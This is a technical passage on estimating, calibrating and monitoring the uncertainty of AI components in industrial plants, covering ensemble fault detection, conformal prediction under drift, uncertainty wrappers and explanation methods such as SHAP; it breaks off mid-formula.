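Measurements on trained models also show the two kinds of uncertainty moving together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a benchmark on small photographs in which their rankings correlated at 0.88 or more. It also describes a comparison in which ensembles came closest to separating them, but no method fully succeeded. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still uses mutual information for its conceptual basis and practical success, but acknowledges that the two kinds often can't be cleanly separated.

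The dispute matters less for deciding whether to accept or flag an output. Chow's rule depends on the chance of error, whatever its cause, so a monitor can use the total uncertainty. The split matters when engineers choose a remedy, because a wrong estimate of it could lead them to label hundreds of photographs when the plant needed a curtain. A separate detector is one way to avoid relying on the subtraction. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* lets noise widen the expected range of a reading without raising an alarm, and uses a separate model of familiar inputs to reject readings from conditions the diagnostic model has not seen.

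### Tests with unknown faults

The most direct industrial test is to leave a fault type out of training. Every diagnosis of that fault is then wrong, because the right answer is not among the model's options. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on vibration recordings from a laboratory motor, leaving out each of six classes (one healthy, five faulty) in turn. The researchers flagged an output when its total entropy was unusually high compared with that of known classes. The table gives averages over the six tests.

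| Method | Unknown class flagged | Known classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 71.4% | 9.0% |
| Bayesian network, 10 passes | 70.4% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble of four networks, one design | 93.9% | 14.6% |
| Ensemble of four networks, two designs | 97.5% | 10.3% |

A Bayesian network here stores a range for each of its weights and draws new values at every pass. The two-design ensemble missed only 2.5 percent of the windows (short stretches of signal) from unknown classes. Dropout did much worse in some cases, flagging only 41 percent when the healthy state was the class left out.

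A 10 percent rate of false flags would still create a lot of work. A monitor that checked one window a minute would raise about 150 false flags a day on a machine with no unknown fault. Jalayer and colleagues reduced the rate to 1.8 percent with a different threshold, which also lowered detection to 89.1 percent. But they chose that threshold using examples of the supposedly unknown class, which a plant would not have.

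The methods also used different network designs, which may explain part of the difference. In addition, the researchers split overlapping windows at random between the training and test sets, so many test windows shared more than half of their signal with a training window. This made the known classes look more familiar than they would on another machine, so the real rate of false flags could be higher.

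The same laboratory recordings are also easy to classify when the motor load is new to the model. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) held out all the recordings made at one motor load, and its ensemble classified all 949 windows correctly. On a second dataset, with a shaft speed held out, a simple logistic regression beat the ensembles of decision trees by 17 to 28 percentage points. These figures measure accuracy, not error detection, but they suggest that good results on the laboratory motor may not carry over to a machine whose speed varies.

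Jalayer and colleagues also added artificial noise to a fifth of the windows. The two-design ensemble flagged 87 to 100 percent of the very noisy windows, but only 48 to 59 percent of the slightly noisy ones. These rates show how well the score detects noise rather than errors. A slightly noisy window may still get the right diagnosis, in which case flagging it would be a false alarm.

### Tests on soft sensors and remaining life

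Many tests of models that estimate quantities check only whether the uncertainty is right on average. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, trained a network to estimate how long an aircraft engine would last, along with a variance. The intervals were meant to contain the true life 95 percent of the time and did so in 93.5 to 95.2 percent of cases. A model that gave every engine an equally wide interval could do as well on average, but its intervals would be no use for choosing which estimates to check.

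*Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) uses a more relevant test. It computes the correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the size of the actual error, and plots how the error changes with confidence. A plant needs this kind of evidence because a monitor works only if large errors tend to come with high uncertainty scores.

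Amirabgir and colleagues show how the choice of test data can make a model look more accurate than it is. About half of the variation in their chips' performance was between production runs rather than within them. Recipe settings stay fixed during a run, so a model given only the recipe cannot fully predict how runs will differ. If engineers train and test the model on chips from the same runs, it can still look accurate because its training data include results from those runs. The researchers therefore tested their model on whole runs excluded from training. They found only modest accuracy and described the model as a screening aid. They say its uncertainty estimates can rank predictions by relative uncertainty but don't give an error rate.

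A trustworthy standard deviation would fit easily into existing quality rules. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, shows mathematically how a soft sensor's uncertainty can be used in the same way as a gauge's. Plants usually move each specification limit inward by about twice the standard uncertainty. With limits of 40 and 60 and a standard uncertainty of 2, a plant would accept product with predictions between 44 and 56 and measure the rest. The derivation includes no test of uncertainty scores against real errors, and the rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty used.

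### Language models

An assistant that answers in sentences does not choose from a short list of classes, and it can word the same answer in many ways. One solution is to ask the question several times and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers name one valve and three name another, the entropy over the groups is 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) estimates process quantities with a language model and similarly takes the spread over repeated runs as a confidence interval. It displays the intervals alongside the true values, which illustrates average fit but does not test whether wider intervals go with worse estimates.

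Repeated answers are informative only if the model's answers can vary. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant. Each model answered every question twice with the randomness setting at zero. Averaged over the models, 65 percent of the diagnoses were right. In one case, Qwen 3.8 named the same incorrect fault both times, which shows that matching answers can be wrong. The case does not show how often this happens, since Kim picked it partly because the answers matched.

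A model can also give the same answer each time it is asked, yet change that answer when the prompt contains wrong information. Kim gave the models data from a real chip-etching machine, and they made 23 correct diagnoses. None changed when Kim repeated the question, but six changed when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis from an outside source. A mistaken note could similarly mislead an assistant that reads technicians' notes.

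The other common method is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few extra words, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe these self-reports as fragile, with calibration that varies widely between prompts and worsens on unfamiliar questions. Plant operators should therefore test them with the exact model and prompts they plan to use.

Questions about plant equipment can be difficult for language models. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tested 14 language models on multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures. Mistral Large, an older model, did best of those the paper lists, answering 61 percent correctly. It had to offer three options on average to include the right answer 91 percent of the time. An operator might find a shortlist of three useful, but an automatic system could not act on it.

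### Confident errors on ordinary input

All of these scores can fail on the hairline crack. The networks in an ensemble learn the same mistake because they are trained on the same photographs with the same wrong labels. Adding more networks makes their agreement look more convincing but doesn't correct the mistake. If the errors were independent, five networks that were each wrong on 1 percent of housings would all be wrong about the same housing only once in 10 billion. Dropout repeats the mistake because it uses a single network trained on those labels, and a distance score misses it because the training set contains many similar photographs.

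An ensemble can also agree because its members all lack the same information. If concept drift at Merck left every raw-material reading in its usual range, all the networks could give the same outdated answer.

A second model helps more if it has different weaknesses. Kim also trained a conventional statistical classifier on the simulated plant's data. The language models gave 371 wrong diagnoses in 1,050 attempts, and the classifier was right in 295 of those cases. A monitor that flagged every disagreement between the two would therefore have caught at least 295 of the language models' errors, or about 80 percent. Both were wrong in the other 76 cases, and the monitor would have missed the error wherever they chose the same wrong fault. It would also have flagged 99 of the language models' 679 correct diagnoses, or about 15 percent.

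The comparison has to happen outside the language model. When Kim instead put the classifier's diagnosis in the prompt and had the language models give the final diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 65 to 77 percent, but the classifier alone reached 83 percent. The models failed to adopt nearly half of the corrections they needed. In this test, it would have been better to use the classifier's diagnosis directly and treat a disagreement as a reason to check.

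### Fitting the score into the control cycle

An uncertainty score is useful in a control loop only if it arrives before the controller has to act. Suppose a network takes 4 milliseconds on the plant's controller and the loop runs every 10 milliseconds. Five networks run one after another take 20 milliseconds and ten dropout passes take 40, so both miss the deadline. A distance score takes one pass and a short comparison, so it may finish in time. Memory is also a limit, because an ensemble of five stores five sets of weights.

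This extra computing time matters less for slower tasks. In the tests by Jalayer and colleagues, the ensembles took about 5.5 seconds to process the whole test set, compared with 13.7 for dropout and 15.3 for the Bayesian network. This is roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds per window, and each window covers 43 milliseconds of vibration. The ensembles were faster because they needed four passes instead of ten, but training them took more than twice as long. These times come from a cloud server processing many windows together, so a small controller processing them one by one would probably be slower.

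Engineers can save computing by letting the networks share most of their layers, but this tends to weaken the score. Gillis and Trappenberg report that in one popular design, BatchEnsemble, the members become nearly identical and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Methods that estimate uncertainty only in the last layer also save computing, but they don't account for uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers compute.

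It is often easier to move the AI component out of the fast loop. If the model only chooses a set-point once a minute, a nearby computer has time to run a full ensemble while a conventional controller handles the millisecond-level control. When the model has to stay in the fast loop, the controller can run a distance check on every cycle and send a sample of inputs to a server, which runs an ensemble on them afterwards to detect problems. The server's result comes too late to stop a single bad command, but it can show that conditions have changed before many more bad commands follow.

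## Calibrating the estimate and keeping it valid as the plant changes

The camera network's softmax scores tend to be too confident on new photographs because it learned them from the training photographs, where it makes almost no errors. Of the verdicts it scores at 95 percent, more than 5 in 100 may therefore be wrong. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, note that people commonly read such scores as certainties, although most are not real probabilities.

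Engineers need a calibration set to turn a score into an error rate. This set contains cases that were not used to train the model and whose correct answers are known. For the camera, these might be housings that a technician has pressure-tested.

### Comparing scores with known answers

A reliability diagram shows how far the confidence scores are from the actual accuracy. The engineer groups the calibration verdicts by stated confidence, such as 90 to 95 percent, and plots the share of each group's verdicts that were right against the group's average confidence. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The steel-surface network that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested made no errors on images with middling scores, so it would have a point far above the diagonal.

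The diagram is least precise at the low error rates that matter in a plant. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, a group of 200 verdicts will contain one error on average but could easily contain none or three.

The Brier score summarises the same comparison in one number. Let *u* be the stated probability that an output is wrong, and let *e* be 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The Brier score is the average of (*u* − *e*)², so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

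Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the AI component's overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the monitor separates outputs with high error rates from outputs with low ones. Unreliability is the average squared gap between the stated and observed error rates.

Suppose the camera misjudges 9 of 900 clear photographs, for which the monitor estimates a 1 percent chance of error. It also misjudges 30 of 100 photographs with glare, for which the monitor estimates 10 percent. The overall error rate is 3.9 percent. The variance is 0.0375, the resolution 0.0076 and the unreliability 0.0040, which gives a Brier score of 0.0339. Raising the estimate for glare to 30 percent would remove the unreliability and lower the score to 0.0299.

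A monitor that stated 3.9 percent for every verdict would also have zero unreliability, but it would have no resolution, so the inspector couldn't tell which housings to check. Calibration makes a useful score trustworthy, but it doesn't add resolution to a score that has none.

### Uncertainty wrappers

One way to get calibrated error rates is to look at the conditions in which the model makes errors and ignore its own scores. The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed the uncertainty wrapper for this purpose. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe how it works in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

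The engineer first lists factors that affect the quality of the input. For the camera, these might be glare, blur and dust on the lens. Factors can also be measured outside the photograph; a light sensor by the loading door, for example, could measure the glare directly. A decision tree then learns which combinations of factors go with wrong verdicts. Each endpoint of the tree, called a leaf, groups photographs with similar error rates. One leaf might hold the photographs with little glare and sharp focus.

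Next, the engineer runs fresh calibration cases through the tree and counts the errors in each leaf. These cases must reflect normal operation, including how often glare occurs. The wrapper then uses an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed, instead of the observed rate.

A separate scope check estimates whether the model is operating outside the conditions it was built for. In the Fraunhofer researchers' traffic examples, it could check that the car is still in Germany. For the camera, it could check the foundry's name on the delivery note, which would catch the new castings even if their photographs looked ordinary.

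Suppose that 3,000 calibration cases fall into the leaf for sharp, evenly lit photographs, and the network judges all of them correctly. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

Plant staff can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a good approximation of this 95 percent bound. The table shows how the bound changes with less data, one error or a higher confidence level.

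| Cases in the leaf | Errors | 95% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.31% |

If Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 percent, the monitor would accept the verdicts in the large leaf and flag every verdict in the small one, even though the network made no errors in either. More calibration cases could therefore reduce the inspector's workload without changing the network.

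The confidence level matters when the tree has many leaves. If each of 20 leaves has a 95 percent bound, then on average one of the 20 bounds may be too low. The Fraunhofer studies use levels between 99 and 99.99 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photographs each of 300 housings provide much less information than one photograph each of 3,000 housings. Jöckel and colleagues had 2.3 million calibration measurements of blood cells, but from only 33 blood samples. If errors vary from one sample to another, bounds calculated as if every cell were independent are too optimistic.

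### Tests of the wrapper

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to repeated observations of the same object. The study used series of ten photographs of German traffic signs, with rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added artificially. A majority vote over the network's answers so far reduced the error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent by the tenth photograph. The new wrapper used features such as the share of earlier photographs for which the network gave the same answer.

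| | Brier score | Variance | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 0.0009 |
| Majority vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 0.0011 |
| Majority vote, errors treated as independent | 0.0490 | 0.0526 | 0.0057 |
| Majority vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 0.0010 |

About half of the improvement from 0.0661 to 0.0356 came from voting, and the rest from better uncertainty estimates. The lowest bound, a 0.72 percent chance of error at 99.9 percent confidence, applied to 65.9 percent of cases.

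The third row shows why multiplying probabilities is risky. If three photographs each have a 10 percent chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.1 percent chance that all three are wrong. But the same dirt or glare can spoil all three, so the real chance may be close to 10 percent. Multiplying gave a slightly better Brier score than the original wrapper with voting, but its estimates were far more overconfident. A plant that photographs each housing several times under the same lamp would have the same problem.

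The tree's sharp boundaries can also make the estimate jump after a small change in input. In a pedestrian-detection example from Gerber and colleagues, this could happen when the distance changed from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried smoother alternatives, including a random forest, which averages many trees. The forest had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122), but its unreliability was much higher (0.113 compared with 0.0007).

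Part of that gap may come from the calculation. A forest can give almost every image its own probability. If the calculation treats each distinct probability as a separate group, many groups contain only one image, so their observed error rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Engineers who compare methods this way should first sort each method's probabilities into the same number of groups.

A wrapper can't pick out the mislabelled hairline crack, because no quality factor distinguishes that photograph from thousands of good ones. But if the calibration answers come from pressure tests rather than the original labellers, the leaf's error rate includes these mistakes. The plant would then know roughly how often they happen, though not on which housings.

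### Conformal prediction

A wrapper estimates the chance that an output is wrong, whereas conformal prediction produces a range of values, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For example, a plant might allow 5 percent of a soft sensor's intervals for film thickness to miss the true value. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the split version, the most widely used, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

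1. Train the soft sensor, and keep 199 measured wafers out of the training data.
2. Estimate the thickness of each of these wafers and record the residual, the absolute difference between the estimate and the measurement.
3. Sort the residuals and take the one at position 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190, counting from the smallest.
4. If that residual is 4 nanometres, report every new estimate as plus or minus 4 nanometres.

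The reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Add the new wafer's unknown residual to the 199 known ones. If the new wafer is no different in kind from the others, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the sorted list. The chance that it is among the 190 smallest is 190/200, or 95 percent. (Ties can only raise this figure.)

This basic version gives every estimate an interval of the same width, so it can't show which estimates are doubtful. An engineer can fix that by dividing each residual by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the value at position 190 is then 2.3, an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre gets an interval of ±2.3 nanometres, and one with a standard deviation of 4 nanometres gets ±9.2 nanometres. The monitor can then accept only estimates whose whole interval lies within the specification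 limits, as in Schmitt's rule.

For the camera, the method outputs a set that contains "pass", "reject" or both, and the monitor can flag any housing that gets both. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds even if the score is random noise, but the sets are then useless. Conformal prediction therefore still depends on a score that ranks errors well.

### What the 95 percent covers

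The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets and new cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that coverage can be too low for one group and too high for another. This happened with the Scania trucks, where one model's prediction sets met their overall coverage target but missed almost every failure.

Even if 95 percent of all intervals contain the true value, the share may be lower for a particular machine or hour. It may also be lower among the outputs that the monitor accepts, because the monitor selects them partly by where their intervals lie. Plants should therefore measure the error rate of accepted outputs separately.

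Calibrating each machine separately restores the guarantee for each one but requires a full calibration set per machine. A plant can't do this for every possible condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that some kinds of conditional coverage are impossible without further assumptions. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that users should at least measure how far a method falls short of conditional coverage.

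A plant's long-run coverage also depends on which cases are in its calibration set. With 199 cases and a 5 percent error level, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Most plants would get between 92 and 98 percent, and a plant that got 92 would keep getting it until it recalibrated. With 1,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points.

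Low error levels require much more data. For a 0.1 percent error level, the position in the sorted list is 0.999 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 998 cases this gives position 999, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The plant needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly that many, the largest residual sets the width of every future interval. A single typing error in the laboratory records could then make all the intervals too wide to use.

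Even then, 0.1 percent is only the expected error rate. There is a 5 percent chance that the true rate for that calibration set is above 0.3 percent, the same figure the wrapper's calculation gives for 999 error-free cases. Merck's five years of batches would barely be enough for such a calibration set, leaving few for training.

### Why plant data break the guarantee

The argument about positions in the list assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Swapping a new wafer with any calibration wafer must therefore leave the data just as likely. Plant data break this assumption in several ways.

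Errors close together in time tend to be similar. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, 199 consecutive errors give about as much information on the average error as 5 independent ones. A calibration set collected on one quiet afternoon may therefore not represent the errors at other times.

Tool wear makes the errors grow or shift gradually, so older residuals understate the current errors. By contrast, a processing chamber may behave steadily for weeks and then change abruptly after maintenance such as a cleaning. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) also lists changes in feedstock and control policy among the causes of drift in soft sensors. It notes that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

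The model's own outputs can change the data too. If the soft sensor overestimates thickness and the controller shortens the deposition time in response, the next wafers may be thinner than any in the calibration set, which can make the soft sensor even less accurate. A calibration set collected while operators ran the process by hand would not contain this feedback.

Finally, plants often choose what to measure. If technicians mainly measure wafers that look suspicious, the residuals will be larger than usual and the intervals too wide. If they mainly measure wafers from a stable product, the intervals will be too narrow for other wafers.

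### Adjusting the interval as results arrive

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the interval after each new measurement. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level with a working level *α*ₜ, which changes by the rule

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here *α* is the target error level, errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. Suppose the target is 5 percent and the step size is 0.005. A miss lowers the working level from 5 to 4.525 percent, so the next interval uses the 191st smallest of the 199 residuals instead of the 190th. Each hit raises the level by 0.025 percentage points, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

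Over *T* outputs, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*) / (*γT*),

where *α*₁ is the starting level. This holds for any data, including data from a plant that is drifting or has just had maintenance. With the values above, the gap is at most 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 outputs. After 1,000 outputs, however, it can be as much as 19 points, so an error rate of 24 percent would still satisfy a guarantee meant to give 5.

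A larger step size makes the guarantee take effect sooner but makes the intervals erratic. With a step size of 0.05, a single miss would lower the working level from 5 to 0.25 percent. A set of 199 cases is too small for a level below 0.5 percent, so the next interval would be infinitely wide and the monitor would flag the output whatever it was.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the stream. A 5 percent error rate over 10,000 wafers allows 500 misses, and all of them could come in the week after a chamber cleaning. So a plant also needs to track coverage over short periods, such as the last 100 measured wafers.

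Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target, while a fixed method's coverage was often far off, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for 4 of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12. Market prices are easier to work with than factory data in one respect, because the true value arrives every day.

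### Late and missing true values

Laboratory results often arrive after the plant has acted on many more estimates. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of the rule in which each result adjusts the estimate made a fixed number of steps later. With a delay of 20 wafers, this amounts to 20 separate sequences, each updated from only one wafer in 20. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.005, the delay raises their bound on the gap after 10,000 outputs from 1.9 to about 38 percentage points. The bound is then too loose to be very useful, although the real gap may be much smaller.

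The harm from a delay depends on how long the errors stay similar. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the process, which is the time the correlation between errors takes to fall to about 37 percent. In one of their simulations, where the memory is about 20 steps, the correlation is still 0.6 after a delay of 10 steps, so a late result is a good guide to the current error. It falls to 0.13 after 40 steps. The ratio of delay to memory predicted performance well when the errors drifted gradually up and down, but less well when their spread changed or the process switched between states.

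A plant that uses a single working level can also overcorrect. Suppose a chamber cleaning makes the soft sensor wrong by 10 nanometres, and 20 estimates go out before the first result returns. All 20 are misses, and together they lower the level by 9.5 percentage points, from 5 percent to below zero. The monitor then flags everything, even if a few corrections would have been enough. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) identifies this overshoot as a risk of delayed feedback. According to *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a system may also be unable to track every estimate until its result arrives, and so lose some results.

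A plant never learns some of the true values. If Merck's model predicts that a combination of raw-material lots will fail, the plant doesn't make the batch and never learns whether the prediction was right. The camera has the reverse problem when an inspector checks only the flagged housings, because the plant doesn't learn the truth about the ones it shipped. A technician with a shortlist of possible faults may be able to confirm the right one only if it is on the list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses this type of partial feedback.

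Random checks are the most dependable remedy. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that can either use its prediction or obtain the true answer, but not both. If it chooses which cases to check at random, its long-run coverage can still be close to the target. It needs to check a share of cases equal to 1 divided by the cube root of the total number, which is about 10 percent of 1,000 cases or 1 percent of a million.

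The plant has to weight these checks correctly. Suppose the camera's monitor flags 500 of 10,000 housings, and the inspector checks them all and finds 45 wrong verdicts. She also checks a random 2 percent of the 9,500 accepted housings, which is 190, and finds one more. She checked only one in 50 of the accepted housings, so that one error stands for about 50. The estimate is then 95 errors in 10,000, or about 1 percent, whereas pooling the checks without weights would give 46 in 690, or 6.7 percent. The weighted estimate is still rough because it depends heavily on a single error.

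A plant that has no true values for a new line must rely on an assumption instead. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) adapts intervals to a new site using only low-cost sensor readings and information such as the weather. The method assumes that, under the same conditions, the same true value produces the same spread of readings at both sites. An ageing or badly installed sensor would violate this assumption, and the readings alone might not reveal it.

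### A test on drifting etch tools

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, tested how much a model gains from continual updates under real drift. Several of them work at Samsung Electronics. They predicted the size of etched features from two sets of chip-etching records, covering 899 and 5,798 wafers. They trained each model on the earliest 25 percent of the wafers and kept the latest 60 percent for a final test.

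The method keeps a simple linear model fixed and adds two corrections, which it updates after every wafer. One adjusts the weights of sensor features that are associated with recent errors. The other corrects for the average recent error of each tool and chamber. The table shows R² in the final test. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

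| Model | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Fixed transformer network | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Updated model without the tool and chamber correction | −0.44 | −0.59 |
| Full updated model | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain came from tracking the recent average error, which is the easiest part for an engineer to understand. But the R² of 0.96 makes the predictions look more precise than they were. On an earlier test period in the same dataset, the updated model's R² was 0.19, although its typical error was smaller (0.165, compared with 0.210 in the later period). The feature sizes jumped during the later period, which added much more variation, and a model could explain most of it by following the jump. The fixed linear model's typical error rose from 0.17 to 1.30.

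The test measures accuracy but not whether intervals keep their stated coverage. It also assumes that each wafer's true value is available immediately after the prediction, in which case a plant would have little need for a soft sensor. Choi and colleagues note that plants typically measure only a sample of wafers, so the gains in normal operation could be much smaller.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model

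*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) distinguishes two retraining schedules for soft sensors. When drift is slow, the plant can retrain daily or weekly. It can also retrain only after a trigger, such as a monitoring measure staying above its limit for several periods in a row. For intervals meant to miss 5 percent of the time, a plant could count the misses among the last 100 measured wafers. If the errors were independent, 11 or more misses would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Correlated errors would cause more false alarms, which is one reason to wait for several periods before retraining.

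The right response depends on what has changed.

| What recent measurements show | Response |
|---|---|
| The stated error rates are wrong, but doubtful outputs still have the larger errors | Recalibrate on recent cases |
| The errors have a steady offset | Correct the offset, then recalibrate |
| The score no longer ranks the errors, or the intervals are too wide to be useful | Retrain, then recalibrate |
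| The conditions are new and few or no true values exist | Withdraw the model and use the fallback |

Recalibration is quick, but it can only widen the intervals of a model that has become inaccurate. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) found in experiments with drifting data that updating the model as well as the interval gave the narrowest intervals while keeping coverage stable. The updated model was less stable at the start, when it had seen little data. This suggests keeping a newly retrained model on trial, with the old model or the fallback still in use, until enough results have arrived.

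The engineer must also keep the retraining data separate from the calibration data, because a model makes smaller errors on cases it has trained on than on new ones. A subtler mistake is to use the calibration set both to choose between two models and to calculate the chosen model's interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that this voids the coverage guarantee. The engineer needs a third set of cases for choosing between models.

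Withdrawing the model makes sense after a major repair or a change of supplier, because old results may no longer apply. The model can return once the plant has collected enough new measurements. An interval with a 5 percent error level needs at least 19 new cases, and with 19, the largest residual would set its width. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier's error rate is below 1 percent, the plant needs 299 cases without an error, which takes a month at ten measurements a day.

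If a tool needs cleaning every two weeks and the plant discards the earlier data each time, it will never collect enough wafers to calibrate the estimate. An engineer could instead use the time since the last cleaning as a factor in an uncertainty wrapper, and pool wafers from the same stage of earlier cycles. This works only if the cycles resemble each other, so it is worth measuring the first wafers after every cleaning to check that the new cycle has started like the old ones.

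## Choosing an explanation method and testing whether it is true to the model

A calibrated error rate doesn't show which sensors or pixels an output depended on. Explanation methods are meant to show this, but they define dependence in different ways, and some of their results have little to do with how the model works. An engineer therefore has to pick a method that suits the purpose and test it before anyone relies on it.

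### A Shapley value for three sensors

SHAP has become the standard tool for attributing a model's outputs to its inputs, according to *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025). It takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff fairly among players.

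Suppose a soft sensor estimates film thickness from temperature, pressure and gas flow. Its average estimate is 100 nanometres, but for this wafer it estimates 113. An engineer can trace the extra 13 by setting all three inputs to typical values, then switching them to this wafer's readings, alone and in combination. Switching temperature alone raises the estimate by 6 and pressure alone by 2, but switching both raises it by 12, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects. Gas flow adds 1 whether or not the other inputs have been switched.

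Pressure therefore adds 2 if it is switched before temperature and 6 if it is switched after. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders.

| Order of switching | Temperature | Pressure | Gas flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, pressure, flow | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Temperature, flow, pressure | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Flow, temperature, pressure | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Pressure, temperature, flow | 10 | 2 | 1 |
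| Pressure, flow, temperature | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Flow, pressure, temperature | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The averages add up to 13, and temperature and pressure share their joint effect equally. For *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is a set of inputs already switched, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output at that point. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. Since 51 sensors can form about 2 quadrillion sets, software usually takes shortcuts, such as sampling some of the orders at random.

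Models that read a window of time have even more inputs. A window of 50 readings from each of 51 sensors contains 2,550 numbers, and a technician can't do much with that many scores. Franco de la Peña and colleagues treat all of a sensor's readings as a single player, which gives one score per sensor. It is more common to score each reading separately and then add up the scores, but they argue that this loses the connections between successive readings.

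### Other ways to explain an output

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. It minimises

Σ *w*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *z* is an altered copy, *f* is the model, *g* is the linear formula, and the weight *w* is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. LEMNA, a variant for security software, fits a mixture of linear formulas instead of one.

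An engineer with access to the network's internals can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. A saliency map is simply a set of these gradients. It can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose a fault score rises by 1 per degree between 200 and 210 °C and then stays flat. At 230 °C the gradient is zero, although the temperature caused the entire score of 10. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *b* to the actual input *x*:

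attribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)] d*t*.

With a baseline of 200 °C, the average gradient over the 30 degrees is 1/3, so the temperature gets an attribution of 30 × 1/3 = 10.

Grad-CAM produces heatmaps from image networks. The late layers of such a network contain feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM computes

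heatmap = max(0, Σ *a*ₖ *A*ₖ),

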